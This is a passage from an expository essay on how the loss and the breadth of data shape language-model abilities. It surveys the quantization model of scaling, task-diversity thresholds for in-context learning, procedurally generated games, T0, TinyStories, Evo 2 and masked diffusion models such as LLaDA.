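Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial dataset with the required structure. Each input has 500 control bits, one of which is on, followed by 100 task bits. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 subtasks, and each subtask is to determine whether a particular set of three task bits contains an odd number of ones. They set α to 0.4, which makes the most common subtask about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. They then trained small neural networks on the whole mixture with an ordinary cross-entropy loss.

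On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average fell smoothly. Networks with more training data or more parameters learned more subtasks, roughly starting with the most frequent. The experiment shows that one average loss can train many separate computations. It can't show that natural text has the same structure, because Michaud and colleagues built that structure into the data.

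The evidence from language models is weaker. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measured the loss of seven Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, on about 10 million tokens of text. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The losses of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model's loss did not, and the paper left it out of the estimate. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on one skill. On most tokens the loss fell at several model sizes. The theory can accommodate this if most tokens depend on several skills, but a theory in which learning is gradual could also explain it.

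In another test, Michaud and colleagues tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients, since predictions that rely on the same part of the network should call for similar changes to the parameters. Many of the groups made sense. In one, the tokens continued a numerical sequence, though the numbers themselves varied. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should fall off with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, which they count as a match because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But that margin is more than twice the value of α itself, so the test could hardly have failed.

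They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also acknowledge that skills may depend on one another, and that their simple account of parameters leaves out the fact that larger networks learn more from the same data.

An experiment on GPT-2 fits the idea that larger models learn more of the rare skills. Radford and colleagues trained four models of different sizes on the same text with the same loss, and asked them factual questions such as who wrote *The Art of War*. The largest answered 4.1% correctly, while the smallest did no better than the 1% scored by a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Recalling one of these facts counts as a rare skill because it is useful for only a tiny share of web text. The experiment doesn't show whether the larger model learned each fact suddenly or gradually.

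Later research gives some support to the idea of hidden jumps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had concealed. It also cites evidence that skills depend on one another. In one study, language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. In another, broad training taught the simpler skills that a narrow skill builds on. If such dependence is common, a skill's frequency alone doesn't determine when a model learns it, and a model may learn a rare skill early because it already has the simpler skills it requires.

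*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the quantization model's discrete skills but disputes when they are learned. It reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of parameters well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. In that model, the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, the network starts learning each skill as it finishes the previous one, so the number of learned skills grows in proportion to the number of steps. Loss then falls equally fast with parameters and with steps, which the paper considers closer to published results. Both models fail when the frequency of the kth most common skill is exactly proportional to 1/k, because they wrongly predict that adding parameters brings no improvement. The paper offers another model for that case.

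*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to training runs that repeat a limited corpus many times. Repetition creates no new rare skills, so the number of different examples still limits what a model can learn. On this account, extra parameters help less when there is little distinct text. The paper uses the theory to motivate a formula that combines model size and unique data. This is evidence that the theory is useful, but not that quanta exist.

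The most serious challenge comes from a theory that does not assume discrete skills. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how fast loss falls with the amount of data from two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and they report that it closely matches results from GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models they trained on the TinyStories and WikiText datasets. The two theories might be compatible, since using a longer context could itself consist of many skills. But if Cagnetta and colleagues are right, a power law in the average loss is not evidence for discrete skills, because one can derive it without them.

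### Arora and Goyal on combined skills

The simplest form of the quantization model ties each prediction to one skill. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start instead from the fact that even a short paragraph requires several skills at once. They assume that loss falls in a regular way as models grow and ask what this implies about skills, without trying to explain how training works.

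A sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd illustrates the link between loss and skill: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could refer to either group, but anyone who knows something about councils and demonstrations knows that it means the councilmen. Suppose we ask a model who feared violence and it gives each answer a probability of one half. Its loss on the question is 1 bit, while a person's would be zero. All of this loss is avoidable, so it is part of the divergence, not the entropy of the text.

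This helps to explain why a small change in loss can go with a large change in ability. Arora and Goyal use a formula fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, in which N is the number of parameters and M the number of training tokens:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/M^0.28

The 1.61 represents the entropy of the text. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.86, of which 0.25 is avoidable. Multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by ten lowers the loss by only 7%, to 1.73, but cuts the avoidable part in half, to 0.12.

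Arora and Goyal picture the corpus as a network linking skills to pieces of text, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Every piece requires a fixed number of skills, chosen at random. Each piece also has multiple-choice questions that test whether a model has understood it, added by a process they don't specify. The model's competence on a skill is its success rate, from 0 to 1, on the pieces that require that skill. They assume that the average loss on these questions is within a factor of about 1.1 of the avoidable loss on ordinary text.

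Suppose a model makes mistakes on a tenth of the pieces. Those mistakes might be concentrated on a few skills. The average alone would allow a fifth of the skills to go wrong in half of the pieces that need them. But each faulty piece also involves other skills, drawn at random, which limits how concentrated the mistakes can be. If every piece requires 8 skills, Arora and Goyal's inequality guarantees that at least 80% of skills go wrong in no more than about 31% of their pieces. With 16 skills per piece, the limit is about 24%. Arora and Goyal infer that more complex text should teach skills better, provided that the loss falls equally fast on it.

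Their main result is about combinations of skills. Suppose a larger model has half the avoidable loss of a smaller one, and pieces of text are joined at random into pairs. A joined piece is about twice as likely to contain a mistake, so the larger model's error rate on joined pieces is about the same as the smaller model's on single pieces. If a single piece requires k skills, a joined piece requires 2k, which we can treat as k random pairs of skills. The guarantee that held for single skills in the smaller model therefore holds for pairs of skills in the larger one.

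If each tenfold increase in scale halves the avoidable loss, the guarantee extends to pairs of skills after one increase, groups of four after two, and groups of eight after three. Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at each one individually after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be competent with most groups of eight. There are about 10³² such groups if order counts, so the training data could contain only a tiny fraction of them. The model would therefore have to be competent at combinations it had never seen.

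The argument depends mostly on the assumption that nature draws the skills for each piece of text at random. Arora and Goyal defend it by pointing out that sentences with ambiguous pronouns appear in many kinds of situations, each with its own demands. That is reasonable for pronouns, but skills in real text tend to cluster. Tax law often appears with arithmetic and seldom with the rules of sonnets. The theory guarantees little about combinations of skills that rarely occur together in the training distribution. Even the unseen groups of eight skills are within the support of that distribution and are missing only from the sample, and Arora and Goyal state that their guarantee does not extend to text from a different distribution.

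The theory also allows for several clusters of text, such as finance, science and everyday writing, which draw on a common set of skills. The total loss is a weighted sum over clusters, like the sum over kinds above. The theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within any one cluster, and in a small cluster it could fall much more slowly than the average.

The paper has little direct evidence about real models. Arora and Goyal report that chatbots could write short texts illustrating a list of language skills, but did worse when the list included harder or less common skills. In the example they print, the chatbot uses a sunset to illustrate a simple understanding of physics.

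### GPT-2's French

GPT-2 is an early example of a model learning a skill from a very small part of its corpus. Radford and colleagues removed non-English web pages from WebText, and a language detector later found only 10 megabytes of French in its 40 gigabytes. This was one part in 4,000, and about 500 times less French than researchers usually gave to systems that learn translation without paired sentences. If GPT-2 had predicted French worse by 1 bit per token, its average loss would have risen by only about 0.00025 bits per token.

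Some of this French was incorrect. One of the translated passages Radford and colleagues print gives the ungrammatical "As-tu aller au cinéma?" for "Did you go to the movies?"

To test translation, Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French equivalent, then a new English sentence and another equals sign. They took the first sentence it wrote as its translation. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a reference version, on a scale from 0 to 100. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its entry in an automatically built dictionary. From French into English, it scored 11.5, better than several earlier systems that had learned without paired sentences but far below the best of them, which scored 33.5. Radford and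 colleagues were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) attributes GPT-2's higher BLEU score for translating French into English (11.5) than English into French (5) to its strong command of English. This fits the idea that a rare task can draw on abilities learned from common ones. To translate into English, GPT-2 had to recognise French words, for which it had little data, and then write English, for which it had nearly the whole corpus. To translate into French, it had to write French sentences using what it had learned from 10 megabytes of text. BLEU scores aren't strictly comparable across languages, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the measure alone. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called GPT-2's translation "rudimentary", which is fair for French to English but overstates its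 ability in the other direction.

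## With the loss held fixed, does more varied data produce more general abilities?

GPT-2 learned some French because its corpus contained some French. A stronger claim is that broad data also teaches models to do tasks the data does not contain. Chollet's argument left open whether this is true. The direct test is to train several models with the same loss on datasets that differ in breadth, then give them all new tasks. This is difficult with internet text because nobody can list the tasks in a web corpus or be sure that a test task is absent from it, so the cleanest experiments use artificial data.

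### Linear regression with a limited pool of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each input is also a list of eight numbers, and its target is calculated by multiplying each number in the input by the matching number in w, adding the results, and then adding some random noise. A sequence contains up to 16 inputs with their targets, all from the same task, and the model has to predict each target before seeing it. It can do this well only by working out w from the earlier examples. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns a task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters.

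Raventós and colleagues used the average squared error as the loss in every run and varied M, the number of different tasks in the training pool. They drew M lists at random before training and used only those, but every sequence had new inputs and noise. Each model in the main comparison trained on 128 million sequences, so a pool of 32 tasks gave 4 million sequences per task and a pool of 32,768 gave about 3,900.

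A model could solve the problem in two ways. The memorizing solution stores the M training tasks and estimates w as a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σ aᵢwᵢ, with aᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of training task i on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. This solution gives the lowest possible loss on the training pool. The general solution is ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line to the examples and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero:

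ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X contains the inputs so far, y contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix. The formula does not use the training pool, and it is the best method for new tasks drawn from the distribution that produced the pool.

In a simpler case, each task is one number, the slope of a line, and the training pool contains only the slopes −1 and 1. A new task has a slope of 0.5, and the model is given the points (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). The total squared error is 1.25 for a slope of 1 and 11.25 for a slope of −1, so the memorizing solution puts nearly all its weight on 1 and predicts 4 at x = 4. Ridge regression estimates the slope as 2.5/5.25, or 0.48, and predicts 1.9, close to the correct 2.

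With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizing solution. They were almost perfect on new examples of the training tasks and poor on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, their behavior gradually approached ridge regression and eventually matched it.

Raventós and colleagues find that the effect of additional training data reverses at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, training on more sequences per task made the model more like the memorizing solution, while above it, more sequences from the same pool of tasks made the model more like ridge regression, and so better at tasks it had never seen. Adding data without adding tasks can therefore make a model either more specialized or more general, depending on how many tasks the pool already has.

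Above the threshold, the model also failed to minimize its training loss. The memorizing solution would have had a lower loss on the training pool at every value of M, although its advantage shrank as M grew. Much as in the earlier argument about log loss, the data determines which model has the lowest squared error, and here that model is the memorizing solution. So the loss and the data do not explain the general ability by themselves. Something about how transformers learn also led them to a solution with a higher loss than the memorizing one.

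### Why a model would prefer the general solution

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the preference as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorizing solution has a lower loss, but it has to store every task, so it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, while the general solution does not. The paper turns this idea into a formula with three adjustable constants and tests it on transformers trained on linear regression, a classification problem, and guessing the mix of colours in an urn from a series of draws. The formula predicts the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

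The same trade-off explains why a model trained on a medium-sized pool of tasks often learns the general solution first and later loses it. The general solution is favored for its simplicity while the model has seen little data, but the loss advantage of memorizing adds up over more training. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time before the model switches to memorizing grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

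*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the amounts of data involved without fitting any constants. In its artificial language, each document belongs to one of D topics, and a topic is a list of frequencies for K words. The general solution counts how often each word has appeared so far in the document. After t words, it gives a word that has appeared c times the probability (c + 1)/(t + K). If K is 32 and a word has appeared 20 times in 128, its probability is 21/160, or about 0.13. This works for any topic, including new ones.

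The specialized solution works out which of the D topics the document belongs to and uses that topic's exact frequencies. It needs only a few words of context, but it has to learn D(K − 1) frequencies from the training data. With N documents of T words each, the ideal learner's extra loss from not yet knowing them precisely is about

D(K − 1)/2NT

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With 512 topics and 32 words, reducing this to 0.1 nats takes about 79,000 words of training text. Ten times as many topics would take ten times as much text. The data needed to learn the counting rule does not depend on D, so a larger number of topics lengthens the period in which the general solution is the better one available.

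Small transformers followed this theory closely. With 32 training topics and a vocabulary of 64 words, a transformer matched the specialized solution on those topics, but on new topics it did worse than if it had given every word the same probability. With 8,192 training topics, it followed the counting rule on both training and new topics. In one run with 512 training topics, the loss on new topics fell at first and then rose again as the model specialized.

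In this theory, any sufficiently large model specializes eventually if it gets enough data about a fixed set of topics. That seems to conflict with the regression experiment, where additional data above the threshold made models more general. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile them. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a pool of Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one, and found evidence of two thresholds:

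- Below the lower threshold, the network ends up memorizing the chains.
- Between the thresholds, it learns the general rule and later replaces it with memorized chains.
- Above the upper threshold, it keeps the general rule for as long as training lasts.

They attribute the lower threshold to competition between two groups of components in the network, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The general rule takes the same number of training steps to appear regardless of the number of chains, so it appears first if memorizing is slow enough. They think the upper threshold exists because the network cannot reliably encode that many chains. The evidence for the upper threshold is less direct because it comes partly from extrapolating how long the general phase lasts as the number of chains increases.

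A storage limit fits two of Raventós and colleagues' results. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and training it four times as long did not move the threshold. Such a limit would also explain why the threshold can be very low in simpler models. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, a theoretical paper from 2025, summarizes a result by Lu and colleagues for a simplified transformer, in which the switch comes when there are as many tasks as dimensions, which would be eight in the regression problem above. Cagnetta and Christensen point out that this simplified model cannot represent the specialized solution exactly. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment* also finds that the switch remains when the training tasks have common structure and does not depend on which tasks the test uses.

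Learning to handle new tasks sometimes makes a model less accurate on familiar ones. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) increased the number of training tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the number of training sequences at 1.2 million. Both learners improved on new tasks. The one that used fixed features of the input got worse on the training tasks, while the one that learned its own features mostly avoided that decline. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) found that, as training continues, the loss on test sequences eventually rises with a small pool of training tasks but falls steadily with a large one. Tasks with more dimensions need a larger pool.

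### The number of tasks and the range they cover

Even a large pool of tasks can be narrow if the tasks are all alike, as it would have been if Raventós and colleagues had drawn a million lists w that pointed in nearly the same direction. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore varied how much of the space of tasks the training covered. With low coverage, transformers learned new tasks from examples only if the tasks came from the same region as the training tasks. As coverage increased, they switched to a solution that worked across the whole space, including the parts they had not trained on. Similar switches occurred in nonlinear problems.

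This result is stronger than the one for M, because the "new" tasks in the first regression experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks. But the tasks that Goddard and colleagues left out of training were still regression problems. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. Many papers report that in-context learning for linear regression still works when the distribution changes, while one study of language found that in-context learning generally worked only on data like the training data. The 2026 paper also cites an experiment in which a model learned faster when trained on a mix of function types, such as linear and quadratic, than when trained on each type separately.

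Raventós and colleagues were cautious about applying their threshold to language, because it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks or how to count them. Their figure of 16,384 to 32,768 tasks depends on the model and the problem. When the problem's dimension was raised to 16 and then to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time. The threshold therefore grew much more slowly than the volume of the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with dimension. This suggests that a model can learn a general method from a very sparse sample of tasks.

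### Video games with more levels

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions. For a long time, a game-playing agent that had mastered ten levels of a game would often fail on the eleventh. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed the game CoinRun to measure this narrowness. The agent runs from left to right past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far end, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can produce as many as they like.

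Each agent trained on between 100 and 16,000 levels, except one that met a new level in almost every game. All trained for 256 million steps with the same reward and algorithm. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by two kinds of neural network, a small one and a deeper one called IMPALA.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
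|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Performance on new levels rises steadily with the number of training levels. The better network makes no difference with 100 levels but a large difference with 4,000, so capacity and variety help most together. A maze game needed far more variety. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 68% of new ones, and they did as well on new mazes as on old ones only after training on around 128,000.

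*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on those levels and on new ones. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point also improved scores on the training levels. The researchers attribute this to the easy levels in a varied set, which prepare the agent for hard ones. In another test, agents that always played the same levels in the same order became competent at the first several, but playing levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

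Both studies trained a separate agent for each game, so they measured generalization to new levels, not new games. In Chollet's terms, this is local generalization. Some features also stayed the same across levels. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so an agent could not learn to distinguish collecting coins from running to the right, however many levels it trained on.

### XLand

XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world from DeepMind, varies the goals as well as the levels (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). Each task combines a landscape, a goal for each player, and the behaviour of the other players. A program builds the goals from simple conditions such as "near a purple sphere" or "see the opponent", joined by "and", "or" and "not". Hide and seek, for example, needs only one condition for the seeker and its negation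 for the hider. The agent reads its goal and gets a reward of 1 at each moment the goal is satisfied and 0 otherwise.

The final agent got some reward in 95% of the held-out test tasks, and in all of those that human players could solve. It could play a version of Capture the Flag, although that game was not among its roughly 700,000 training games. When it faced an unfamiliar problem, it often experimented, moving objects around until it reached a rewarded state. About 30 minutes of extra training on a new task often improved its performance greatly, while an agent that started from scratch often failed completely.

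XLand is weaker evidence about breadth than CoinRun because several things changed at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed range of tasks did not succeed, so the researchers had a program select tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point in training. They trained five generations of agents, each learning partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The first two generations also had a different reward, which encouraged them to achieve a goal and then undo it. Early agents trained without the task selection and the special reward failed to learn anything useful. The result shows that one agent can handle a very wide range of goals in one world, but not that training on a wide range of goals is enough to produce such an agent.

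### The claim that reward is enough

Agents in both CoinRun and XLand learn from very simple rewards. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed the far more general hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". An animal whose only reward was food might have to learn to see, to remember places, and to predict what its rivals will do. The reward could be simple because the difficulty would come from the environment. This hypothesis extends the argument for a narrow objective with broad data to intelligence in general.

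TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that its defenders mostly repeat that the known facts are consistent with it. That objection has some force, because the hypothesis does not specify how rich an environment has to be, so anyone can explain a failure by saying that the environment was too simple. In XLand, for example, the environment was rich and the reward simple, yet the agents still needed a carefully managed choice of tasks.

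Other critics dispute the role of reward. *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that reward maximization can't explain what we observe about natural and artificial intelligence, and that its successes come from a limited class of applications. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes that a single number can represent everything an agent should care about. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues distinguish this dispute from their own subject, Richard Sutton's older claim that all goals can be expressed as maximizing reward. They work out the conditions under which that claim holds. Even if we could express every goal as a reward, training on that reward might not produce the abilities needed to achieve it.

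### Training a language model on many tasks

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) tested the effect of varied language data by deliberately choosing the training tasks. Researchers collected 62 existing datasets and sorted them into 12 tasks, such as summarization and sentiment classification. Contributors wrote instructions, or prompts, that turned each example into ordinary text. For a dataset of paired questions from Quora, one prompt is written as a site administrator asking whether two posts can be merged. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 11 billion parameters on this mixture, using log loss on the correct responses, and called the result T0.

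T0's training left out four of the tasks. One was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. T0 improved on the original model on all 11 datasets for the missing tasks. It matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of them, although GPT-3 had about 16 times as many parameters.

T0 had much more training on questions and answers than the original model, so those comparisons do not isolate variety. Two other experiments come closer. In one, the researchers kept the datasets and the number of training steps constant and changed the number of prompts per dataset. One prompt per dataset was much better than none. Going from one to an average of 5.7 raised the typical score on eight of the 11 held-out datasets. A further increase to an average of eight, which included prompts for tasks such as writing a question to fit an answer, raised it on nine. In the other experiment,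 the researchers increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55. The typical score rose each time on all five datasets that remained held out. Adding datasets also changed the content of the mixture, so part of the gain may come from the particular datasets added rather than from variety.

Researchers on a similar project, FLAN, found that training on many tasks made a model with 8 billion parameters worse at held-out tasks, whereas the T0 team saw improvements with as few as 3 billion. The T0 paper suggests that its model may have done better because it had earlier been trained to fill in missing words, or because its prompts were more varied, but the team did not test these explanations separately. The number of tasks alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model improves at held-out tasks. The T0 team also grouped datasets into tasks mainly by format, which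 it admits is imperfect, so a "new" task may use skills the model had already learned from the training mixture.

### Restricted data: TinyStories and Evo 2

If broad data produces general ability, a next-token predictor trained on narrow data should be capable within its subject and weak outside it. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li tested this in *TinyStories* (2023). They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a large collection of short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained only on these stories, could write several paragraphs of fluent and mostly consistent text. The smallest version of GPT-2 often could not, despite having more than ten times as many parameters and far broader training. A small model can therefore learn grammar and simple narrative well if its training data leaves out subjects such as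 tax law and football results, but it learns nothing about those subjects.

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on a huge amount of narrow data. Brixi and colleagues introduced it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025). Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next letter of DNA on about 9 trillion letters. That is three times as many tokens as Dolma, the text corpus described earlier, but with an alphabet of essentially four letters. The model became good at several biological tasks without separate training for them, such as predicting which variants of the human gene BRCA1 are harmful. The data was varied enough to support many uses within genetics, but it did not give the model any ability to discuss genetics in English.

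Evo 2 was trained on nine trillion letters of DNA, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes because of the risk of misuse. The model predicted those genomes poorly, and its predictions about mutations in the proteins of human viruses were close to chance. These viruses use the same genetic code as their hosts, so a model that had learned fully general rules of biology might have done better. This is one gap in one specialized model, so it doesn't establish what happens when developers filter dangerous topics out of a general corpus.

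### Capacity, frequency and shared structure

The results seem to conflict on whether larger models generalize better. In the regression problem, adding capacity to a small transformer raised the number of tasks it needed before it would generalize. In CoinRun and Procgen, larger networks generalized better. A likely explanation is that a model needs enough capacity to represent the general solution, but any capacity beyond that also makes memorizing easier. Even the small transformer could represent something close to ridge regression. CoinRun's small network scored only 90% even with unlimited levels, so extra capacity there helped with playing the game itself.

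A count of tasks also ignores how often each one appears. Raventós and colleagues gave all their tasks the same frequency. If 32 tasks in a pool of 32,768 supplied 99% of the 128 million sequences, each remaining task would appear only about 39 times. We can't tell from the experiment whether such a pool would act like a large one or a small one, and real text is closer to this pool than to an even one. By the earlier frequency calculation, the rare tasks would also have little effect on the average loss. Uneven frequencies may still help in other ways. Raventós and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues on a simple artificial problem, where in-context learning required both some rare classes and data in which the same items recur close together.

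The tasks must also have something in common. All 32,768 regression tasks follow the same rule with different numbers, which is why one method solves them all. If each task were an arbitrary table that paired inputs with random outputs, a model could train on a million tables and learn nothing about the missing entries of the next one. Stooke and colleagues deliberately gave every XLand task the same physics, controls and types of object. Internet text also has a lot of common structure, since most of it describes one world in a few widely used languages. That makes transfer between its subjects plausible, but we can't use the size of a corpus or the number of its topics to predict how much transfer to expect between two particular subjects.

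## With the data held fixed, how much does the form of the loss matter?

The experiments with pools of tasks and game levels kept the loss constant and changed the data. The reverse experiment trains several models on the same data with different losses. Researchers can run it without listing the tasks in the corpus, but it takes a lot of compute, because broad abilities appear only in large models and researchers have to train each one from scratch. The best-controlled comparisons therefore use small models, while the largest comparisons use models trained on different data.

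### Masked diffusion

For text, the main alternative to next-token prediction is masked diffusion, which trains a model to fill in blanks. For each training text, the computer picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The model then gives probabilities for all the hidden tokens, using the visible ones on both sides. The loss is

L(θ) = E[(1/t) · Σ −log q(xᵢ | visible tokens)], summed over the hidden tokens xᵢ.

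Suppose t is 1/3 and the computer hides "kettle" and "stove" in "The kettle is on the stove". If the model gives "kettle" a probability of 0.125 and "stove" a probability of 0.5, the two words add 3 bits and 1 bit to the total. Dividing that total of 4 bits by t gives a loss of 12 bits. The division makes up for the visible words, which add nothing to the total. To write new text, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, usually beginning with the tokens it predicts most confidently.

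Masked diffusion still uses log loss but applies it to different predictions. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, note that its average loss equals the log loss of a model that predicts the tokens one at a time in a random order. The order makes no difference for an ideal predictor, because the probabilities of the tokens multiply to the probability of the whole text in any order. Masked diffusion and next-token prediction therefore have the same lowest possible loss, and the same distribution reaches it. The earlier argument that a perfect text predictor has to perform every task in its corpus applies to both.

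However, the order of prediction can matter a great deal to a real model. On the web page that lists products followed by their prime factors, a left-to-right model always has to factor the product, while a masked diffusion model is sometimes given both primes and only has to multiply them.

### LLaDA and its successor

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, argue that the main abilities of language models come from fitting the distribution of text, not from predicting it left to right. To test this, they trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, on 2.3 trillion tokens and compared it with Meta's LLaMA3 8B, a next-token model trained on 15 trillion. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a successor, iLLaDA, on 12 trillion tokens and compared it with Qwen2.5 7B, a next-token model trained on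 18 trillion. The table gives the models' scores before any fine-tuning.

| Test | LLaDA | LLaMA3 8B | iLLaDA | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 65.9 | 65.4 | 74.8 | 71.9 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 49.8 | 57.6 | 71.3 | 63.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 72.5 | 79.1 | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.7 | 53.1 | 81.9 | 78.9 |
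| HumanEval (programming) | 33.5 | 34.2 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 38.2 | 47.4 | 57.8 | 63.6 |

The diffusion models can do the same kinds of things as the next-token models, and neither kind is better on every test. The gaps on individual tests are hard to interpret because the models were trained on different data. Nie, Zhu and colleagues suspect that differences in data explain both LLaDA's strengths, such as mathematics, and its weaknesses. The iLLaDA paper acknowledges that its comparison is not fully matched.

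Scores also depend on how researchers run the tests. On the eight tests that the iLLaDA paper uses for untuned models, iLLaDA averages 63.9 and Qwen2.5 7B averages 63.3. But the LLaDA paper lists higher scores for the same Qwen model on all eight, averaging about 69.6, which would put iLLaDA well behind instead of slightly ahead. After fine-tuning on instructions, iLLaDA averages 67.1 on a different set of tests and Qwen averages 77.1. Nie, Min and colleagues think this gap is largely due to Qwen's additional training by reinforcement learning.

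The LLaDA paper also made a better-matched comparison, between LLaDA models and next-token models trained on the same data. The 1-billion-parameter models also shared the same architecture, while the larger ones differed slightly in size. Trained with up to 10²³ arithmetic operations, the two kinds of model did about equally well overall on six tests. LLaDA improved faster with scale on MMLU and GSM8K but lagged on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. This is the most direct evidence that left-to-right prediction is not necessary for broad abilities.

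### The cost of changing the objective

Similar abilities may take very different amounts of computation to learn. Wang and colleagues measured this by training about 1,700 models, with up to 2.1 billion parameters, on the same corpus. Their main measure is how many times as much computation a diffusion model needs to reach the same loss as a next-token model. They also tested block diffusion, which splits the text into short blocks and predicts them from left to right, filling in blanks within each one. In some of these models, one part of the network reads the earlier text and another fills in the blanks.

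| Objective | Computation, ordinary architecture | Computation, split architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks anywhere in the text | 12.8 times | not tested |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 times | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 16 tokens | 7.8 times | 6.3 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 5.9 times | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 4.1 times | 3.0 times |

With a block of one token, the model would fill a single blank after the earlier text, which is next-token prediction. The disadvantage shrinks steadily as the objective gets closer to next-token prediction, and Wang and colleagues conclude that some left-to-right bias helps a model learn language. At 10²⁰ operations, their fitted curves imply a loss of about 2.38 nats per token for next-token models and 2.78 for full masked diffusion.

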